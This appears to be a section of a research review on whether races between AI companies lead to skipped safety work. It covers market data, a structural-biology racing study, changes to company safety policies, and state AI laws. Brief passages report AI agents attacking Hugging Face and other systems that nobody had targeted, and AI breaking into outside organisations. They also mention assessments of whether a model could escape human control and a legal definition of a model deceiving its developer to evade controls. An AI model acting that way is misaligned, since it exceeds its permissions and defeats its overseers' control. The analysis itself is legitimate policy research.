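No published AI-race experiment appears to have varied the prize or the expected length of the race. The closest evidence comes from experiments on contests in general. According to Fernández Domingos and Han, these show that people often take more risk when a contest is closer to winner-takes-all or when they are unlikely to win, but the effect depends on the rules and on who is playing. This gives some support to the claim that first-mover rewards encourage shortcuts. Fernández Domingos and Han also cite D. J. Zizzo's 2002 repeated patent-race experiment as a precedent for their own, but say that contest experiments have rarely let participants go faster by accumulating risk to themselves.

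## Data on the value of being first and on rushed work

Most of the models assume that the first company to reach a new capability gains far more than the second. In today's AI market, the leading companies do earn most of the money, but followers match their capabilities within months.

### Who earns the money

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by August 2026. Developers pay much more for the leaders' models than for open-weight ones. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, closed providers, which do not publish their models' weights, took 96 percent of revenue between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation data cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings*. Business Standard's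 *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open-weight models handled nearly a third of the text on OpenRouter by late 2025. Judging by these two shares, customers paid roughly twelve times as much per unit of text for closed models, though the periods don't match exactly.

Only part of this premium can be a reward for being first. Customers also pay for quality and support, and some closed providers entered late. Anthropic released its first public chatbot months after OpenAI's ChatGPT. In another industry, Google was far from the first search engine. Askell and colleagues noted that some business scholars think latecomers often have the advantage. Market records also tend to overstate how well pioneers do, because they often leave out firms that entered first and failed.

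Switching costs could protect a leader, but they look fairly low. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found that 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 percent used open ones, so at least 30 percent used both. A company that already uses several models can easily move work to a better one. Developers on OpenRouter seem to do this often. By August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there were open-weight. These models are cheap, so the leaders may have lost little revenue. The rankings also don't track whether individual customers stayed. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the research as partly advocacy.

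User data may also give first movers an advantage, which is why Choi and colleagues assumed that a first mover keeps most of the market. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that people can run open-weight models privately, without sending data to the developer. If user data were decisive, the developers of these models should have fallen well behind. They haven't, but this is weak evidence because many of them also run their own services and may learn from the output of the leaders' models.

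### How quickly followers catch up

The usual way to measure a follower's lag is to look backwards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from the day an open-weight model became available to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until the next open release.

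Other groups get somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, while Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both tested hacking skills.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
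| Raschka | General ability, best open model in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best US open model in December 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Hacking skills, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

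The real lags are probably longer than these estimates. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. But all the estimates compare open models with closed ones, and the lags between the leading closed companies are probably shorter.

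It isn't clear whether open models' lag behind closed ones is shrinking. The AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had fallen from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That seems unlikely if open models make some of their progress by copying the leaders, since a company can't pull ahead by copying.

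Prices also fall quickly. Business Standard reports Mozilla's finding that performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. That is equivalent to a steady fall of about 35 percent every four months. A company that reaches a capability first can therefore charge a high price for it only briefly, and must keep improving its models to maintain its premium.

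### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A lead of a few months would be worth much more if the leader could use its best AI to extend it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded in 79 percent of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models.

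OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. These answers reflect the value of having agents at all. Rivals have agents too, so the advantage of being first is only the difference between the leader's agents and theirs. If the success rate on the shorter tasks rose steadily from March to October, a company whose agents were four months behind OpenAI's would complete about 33 percent of those tasks instead of 46 percent, which gives OpenAI a real but hardly decisive advantage.

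A Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), includes several reasons for caution. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the success rates don't measure ability alone. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind the two latest models. Agents' working time per researcher rose elevenfold, but the resulting models improved much less. OpenAI found that leading models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's index, about 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference may partly come from the different periods and versions of the index. The effect could still grow, because most of the increase in agents' work came after June and may not have reached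 finished models yet.

Even without this effect, a lead can last longer than the backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes that lag from the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. In 2026, open-weight models were 8 points behind on average on Epoch AI's index. Gaining 8 points would take about seven months at 14 points a year, or about six months at 16.4 points a year.

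### How soon companies expect the next capability

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Such a system could make a company's lead self-reinforcing. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research "intern" by that month. The intern carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

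Mozilla's estimates point to a similar date. It estimates that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours in September 2026. If that length kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would reach a month of full-time human work sometime between about June and September 2028. OpenAI's results are compatible with this pace, because its agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours in October than on tasks half as long in March.

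We can learn little from such extrapolations about the hardest parts of research, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's staff still think they are better at this than the agents, but one of them was not at all confident that this would last.

A company's target isn't necessarily what it expects to happen, but some people inside OpenAI seem to take the short timeline seriously. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when OpenAI announced the intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

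### The actual prize and the believed one

The target date of March 2028 is about 16 months away, which allows a comparison between the real market and Han and colleagues' model. Suppose the first company to build an automated researcher gains only a temporary lead, worth four months of the competitors' combined current income. The prize is then a quarter of what they earn over those 16 months. The ratio is the same in the model's race of 10,000 rounds, where firms that copy each other displace unsafe firms at any disaster probability above 0.44, as long as they notice shortcuts quickly.

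In the model's 100-round race, the corresponding threshold is 0.77, and the prize per round is 25 times the income per round. To match that ratio over 16 months, the prize would have to be worth about 33 years of the companies' combined current income, far more than any advantage measured so far. A company could expect such a prize only if it believed that automated research would make its lead permanent or open far larger markets that rivals could not enter.

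A company acts on the reward it expects, which is harder to observe than its revenue, but share prices give some indication of it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, US technology companies briefly lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Investors had apparently expected the leaders' position to be worth a great deal. But much of the loss fell on the chipmaker Nvidia, so it also reflected doubts about future demand for chips.

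Spending is an even less direct sign of the value of being first. Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. They must expect a huge market for AI, but they could spend this much even if they expected several companies to share that market.

A close follower should make being first less valuable, because the lead will soon disappear, but can also make a race feel more urgent. In July 2026, an earlier Kimi model took first place on a widely watched coding leaderboard. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded that the United States must not slow AI development with excessive regulation.

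### Competition and quality in structural biology

The closest natural test of whether a larger prize leads to worse work comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and compete to publish them first. The scientists deposit their results in a shared database that scores every structure the same way. The scores measure how detailed the data are, how well the structure fits the data and how many physically unlikely features it has. Hill and Stein combined these scores into one quality index.

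They also needed to know how attractive each project had looked before anyone finished it. To estimate this, they predicted how often other scientists would cite the result in its first three years, using facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction explains only about 18 percent of the variation in citations, but scientists choosing a project can't foresee its success perfectly either.

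The main sample contains 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, each the first of its protein. Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted appeal with projects at the 10th. The more appealing projects were about 60 percent more likely to involve a late-stage race between two teams. Projects typically take 1.8 years from data collection, and scientists finished the more appealing ones two and a half months sooner. The quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

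Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity reduced the difference in quality by only about 10 percent, which suggests that appealing proteins being harder to work on explains little of it. Structures from the same senior researcher were about half a standard deviation worse when the project was more appealing, so the difference also wasn't just due to careless scientists choosing popular topics.

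A better check uses 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups that aimed to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only about a fifth of their structures and cared less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as a project's appeal rose, but much less steeply than in ordinary laboratories, and they spent slightly longer on the more appealing projects. Hill and Stein estimate the effect of competition by subtracting this pattern from the one in ordinary laboratories. They also compare human proteins, where races are more common, with proteins from other species.

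| Comparison | Effect on time | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|
| High and low appeal, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months faster | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, minus the pattern in the public groups | More than 4 months faster | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human and other proteins | About 2 months faster | 0.2 standard deviations lower |

Laboratories that turned out to have a rival in a late-stage race finished about five months sooner than others, but their work was practically as good, which fits the pattern less well. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the fear of a rival, and that an actual race is a poor measure of that fear. This is plausible, but the measure was good enough to show a difference in speed.

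They therefore also ran an experiment, in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told each one that a rival team was either very likely or very unlikely. Those told to expect a rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17, and their score for planned quality checks was 3.4 percent lower. Among more than 8,000 scientists across a wider range of fields, the threat of a rival shortened planned work in every field and reduced planned checks in nearly all of them. The projects were imaginary, however, and fewer than a tenth of the scientists contacted replied. The scientists also cut their planned time by a third but hardly reduced their planned checks, so some of the extra speed may come from working harder or putting other projects aside.

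The prize in these races is modest. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though the winners received more attention. People may therefore rush even when the runner-up keeps much of the reward.

### How much later work repaired

Other scientists eventually made up most of the quality lost to racing. When Hill and Stein replaced each structure with the best later version, about three quarters of the gap disappeared. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version took 4.1. In the meantime, many structures were of limited use for designing drugs. By a common standard, about 35 percent of those from ordinary laboratories were not detailed enough for that purpose.

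The repairs were also expensive, because improving a structure usually means growing a new crystal and repeating the experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that they have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971, assuming about $120,000 per structure, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion after allowing for uncertainty in the cost per structure. The higher figures count every repeated structure, including those that did not improve on the original, so they probably overstate the cost of racing.

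### What carries over to AI companies

Hill and Stein would expect similar results in other fields where competitors agree on which projects are valuable, losing is costly, and quality depends more on steady work than on lucky breakthroughs. AI companies clearly agree on which projects are valuable, and they at least expect losing to be costly. The third condition holds for much of safety testing, where more time allows more tests, but less clearly for research into how to control more capable systems, which may need new ideas.

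The study supports the claim about prizes better than the claim about timelines. Proteins naturally differ in appeal, so the size of the prize varies in the data, but there is no similar variation in how close a discovery is. A larger prize also has its effect partly by attracting more teams. In AI, the cost of computing power keeps most newcomers away from the frontier, so a larger prize might have less effect, unless it makes the existing companies compete harder.

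Quality also means something different in the two fields. For protein structures, it means the quality of the product itself, and anyone can look up a structure's score. AI customers can notice when a model writes bad code, so competition may improve that kind of quality. They are much less likely to notice that a company skipped a test for a rare but dangerous failure, so companies may cut safety work more readily than scientists cut quality.

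Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding races. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone. According to Hill and Stein, the custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained. AI has far fewer leading competitors, which should make such restraint easier, but they are all pursuing much the same goal and can't divide it up the way biologists did with proteins.

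The comparison is weakest on repair. AI companies replace their models within months, so they can correct many ordinary faults much faster than biologists corrected protein structures. But a company can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and the AI Security Institute calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Biologists could let a rival's careless work stand for three years and then redo it, but a catastrophe caused by AI could not be repaired this way.

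## What AI companies have said and done under competition

To support the claim, a case has to show that an AI company gave up safety work it would have done if not for a rival.

### Shorter tests before release

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

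In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its most powerful models. Testers of GPT-4, which was released in 2023, had six months. One said testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing and linked the change to pressure to stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

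Both explanations may be partly true. Automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, so less testing was lost than the fall from months to days suggests. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for, and testers needed time to find the unexpected ones in GPT-4. The 2024 case is stronger evidence in one respect, because a company that sets a launch date before it has the test results has already limited how long testing can take. However, companies in many industries set launch dates this way without being in a race.

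Under similar pressure, Anthropic instead delayed a release. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, reports that the company's safety staff warned Amodei in February 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the decision painful because of the market pressure.

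OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, halting its rollout on September 28, 2026, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety*.

These two cases show that companies under competitive pressure can still wait when they have a specific warning about a specific model. They are less informative about tests that no one ran but that might have produced a warning. The record is also lopsided, because companies like to publicise their restraint, while shortcuts usually become known only if employees talk to reporters.

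### Models released before their safety reports

A safety report, which companies call a system card or model card, describes how a company tested a model and what it found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying the model was not a frontier model. Neither company gave competition as a reason. A late report doesn't prove that tests were missing, since a company can test a model before release and write up the results afterwards. But people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro before outsiders could check what testing Google had done.

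Safety reports have been much rarer in China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all by Chinese developers, between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The developers published safety reports for only 3.6 percent of the models, or about 31. Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page system card that includes independent evaluations, DeepSeek has commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking abilities of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

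Companies started publishing more of these reports while they were still racing, which suggests that the earlier gap may owe more to a lack of rules than to competition. Thorbecke attributes the change to the debate abroad and to growing pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, two leading companies said in their safety policies that their safeguards could depend on what their rivals do. Google wrote in February that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, arguing that certain protections do little for society unless every company with high-risk systems applies them. In April, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to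 confirm that the risk had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

This is close to the situation in Polborn's model, where a firm that is stricter than its loosest rival falls behind without making anyone safer. The argument is strongest for misuse, because one model's refusal to help a terrorist achieves little if another company's model will help. It is weaker for accidents, because each badly controlled system is a separate source of danger, so a company that relaxes its safeguards adds to the total risk.

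The company that would benefit from weakening its safeguards also decides whether its rival's are comparable. Once it has weakened them, a third company can cite both companies as a reason to do the same.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Of the AI companies, Anthropic has most explicitly cited competition as the reason for weakening a promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger that it could not protect against. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

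On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with two lists in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the second list by itself. It attributes this to a "collective action problem": if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

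Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation in a post on the same day, and only part of it concerns rivals. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. Finally, no single company could provide some of the protections that Anthropic might need for future models. The research organisation RAND had described security strong enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible".

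A company with no rivals would face the same ambiguous tests and unsolved security problem, but it could wait for solutions. Anthropic expected to lose its place at the frontier if it waited. Competition is therefore plausibly part of the cause, but the company's statements do not show how large a part. Anthropic also has a reason to emphasize competition, because blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that a promise had become too hard to keep.

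The change was smaller than it looked in one respect. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic also wrote that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals overtook it. It gave up the promise because of a race it expected, which fits the point that believing in a race can affect safety before any rival has acted.

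Some commitments remain, but they depend on what rivals do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model | To delay as long as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
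| A competitor has a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These commitments apply when a company has a safe lead or when all the companies in the race are careful. They include no promise to delay when a close rival is careless, the situation in which the models predict the most shortcuts. Alder would promise to test if it was well ahead of Birch or if Birch tested too. That promise could be enough in a coordination problem if each company could see what the other was doing, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

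Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In February, the second of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" a capable group cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By July, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it applied to models that could replace scarce human experts, for weapons with effects at least comparable to COVID-19. Requiring a model to replace experts makes the threshold harder to reach, while the lower level of damage makes it easier, so an outsider can't easily tell whether the policy became looser.

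Anthropic's record also includes evidence against the claim. In May 2025 it began using its stronger protections against biological and chemical weapons without waiting for its rivals, and found the burden reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) attributes it partly to hiring. Amodei asks people who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in that practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into a race for speed as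 well as a race to the top.

### What departing employees say

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo also left OpenAI over safety that year. In Mills (2026), *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Kokotajlo says that he has been invited back to give talks to employees of AI companies, and that people there keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

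Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before receiving the stock options it had promised. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that Coxon posted on September 8, 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The posts drew more than 100 million views.

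People who give up money to say something are probably sincere. Coxon's account carries extra weight because it covers two competitors, one of which presents itself as the more careful. But the most worried employees are the most likely to leave, and these statements describe a general attitude, not a particular test that a company would have run without rivals.

Their testimony does support the part of the claim about reluctance, since many people inside the companies seem to dislike the risks they are taking. It is harder to say whether rivals or investors are pushing them. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. A company with that much to repay would hurry even without a close competitor.

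### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) asked 272 experts how serious 24 kinds of AI risk, including competition among AI developers, would be over the next five years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what the others wrote, and may then change their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause each of five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

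Competitive dynamics had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and higher than the other 22 risks. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance of a catastrophe from competition if companies and governments carried on as they were (95 percent confidence interval: 12.0 to 21.6). Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5 percent.

The experts also estimated the risks with practical safety measures in place. All 24 risks still had more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and five, not including competition, had more than a 10 percent chance. The experts therefore expected the measures to reduce the danger from competition by at least two fifths, but thought it would remain considerable.

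This is a measure of opinion, as Saeri and colleagues stress. The interval shows how uncertain the panel's average is, not how accurate the experts are. The experts may also have had different outcomes in mind, because one example of a catastrophe, a loss of $100 billion, is much less severe than the other, a million deaths.

The survey cannot test whether competition causes shortcuts, because its definition of competitive dynamics already included a greater likelihood that companies in a race release unsafe systems. Experts judged how bad the consequences would be. Many of the experts also co-wrote the paper, as did Han, whose race models have shaped much of the theory, so the survey's agreement with those models is not fully independent support.

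### Calls for everyone to slow down

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, though neither had to make that choice. About a month later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone. The two positions are consistent, since a company that thinks only a joint pause is useful has little reason to commit to pausing alone.

In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its central line is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Amodei, several of Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's head of safety signed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed, according to *Cooperating against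 Catastrophe*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so signing it did not oblige any company to slow down.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

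The plan has three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which reduces its lead only slightly. Amodei noted that some kinds of agreement among companies would be legally difficult without government support. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon also said they supported slowing down.

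The timing suggests the executives had become more worried. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their AI had broken into other organisations' systems. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms that learn of a greater danger become more willing to slow down together, which may explain the September statements. Public pressure may also explain them, since Coxon's posts appeared four days before Amodei's essay. We can't tell from the statements alone which mattered more, or whether any of the executives would keep to a slowdown if a rival broke it.

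### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company gives better evidence of its intentions when it accepts a disadvantage. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better *alignment*, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

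Anthropic did this without waiting for its rivals, nine months after it stopped promising to do so. The company was evidently still willing to act alone after weakening the promise, but it could now decide when. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. That is less enthusiastic than the response to Hassabis at Davos.

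The delay probably does little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable, and proposed that the law require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to make their own estimates of how much a waiting period would delay ASI in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

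| Measure | Estimate by | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
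| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Repeated waits cause more delay than a single late start because they slow each generation of models, but the delay is still well short of the year or two Amodei hoped for. At the ratio in the last row, a year's delay would require waits of about six months. All five figures come from versions of one forecasting model, so their rough agreement doesn't show that they are right.

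The stated purpose of the pause was to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned, and six weeks of work on those problems could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. But if the pause sets Anthropic's research back by only a few days, the company has given up much less of its lead than six weeks suggests.

Investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Purchases by index funds may explain part of the rise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that these funds had to buy the stock that day because a major index provider was adding it. The commentary also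 notes that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, with new models on September 22 and November 9.

An earlier delay may have set Anthropic back further. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, a company near the front of the race gave up some of the first-mover prize for the sake of safety, which would not happen in the simplest race models. However, the estimate of how much Anthropic gave up is Amodei's own.

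The Associated Press reports that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and that METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that much of the increase came from AI assistance. In the July version of Anthropic's policy, one threshold for requiring the company's strongest safeguards is a doubling of progress that plausibly comes from automated research. METR's estimate covers a narrower range of tasks and uses a different baseline, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it suggests that the company is close.

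Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay itself. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The best evidence for the delay is the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, before it sold shares. In it, the company told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties, so Anthropic very probably did move the date. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm such a delay directly if they could see its training plans and were free to publish their findings.

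## What governments can detect, and how quickly

A government can slow a company that takes safety shortcuts only if it finds out in time and has the legal power to act. In the auditing example, a regulator that could slow an unsafe company to no less than half the speed of a safe one had to catch it within half the time safe development takes. The American laws passed so far deal mostly with detecting shortcuts.

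| Law | In force from | Main deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | One independent audit a year | $1 million, then $3 million |
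| European Union, AI Act (largest models) | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Give notice of a very large model within two weeks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of these four, only the EU law lets officials take a model off the market. The states rely on fines, which are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum fine in Illinois as $3 million, for repeat violations. With revenue of $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in that much in under half an hour. An EU fine of 3 percent of that revenue would be almost $2 billion.

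### Reports after an incident

Under SB 53, a company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because skipping a safety test doesn't count as one. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. Three involve harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but this counts only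 if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk has materially increased.

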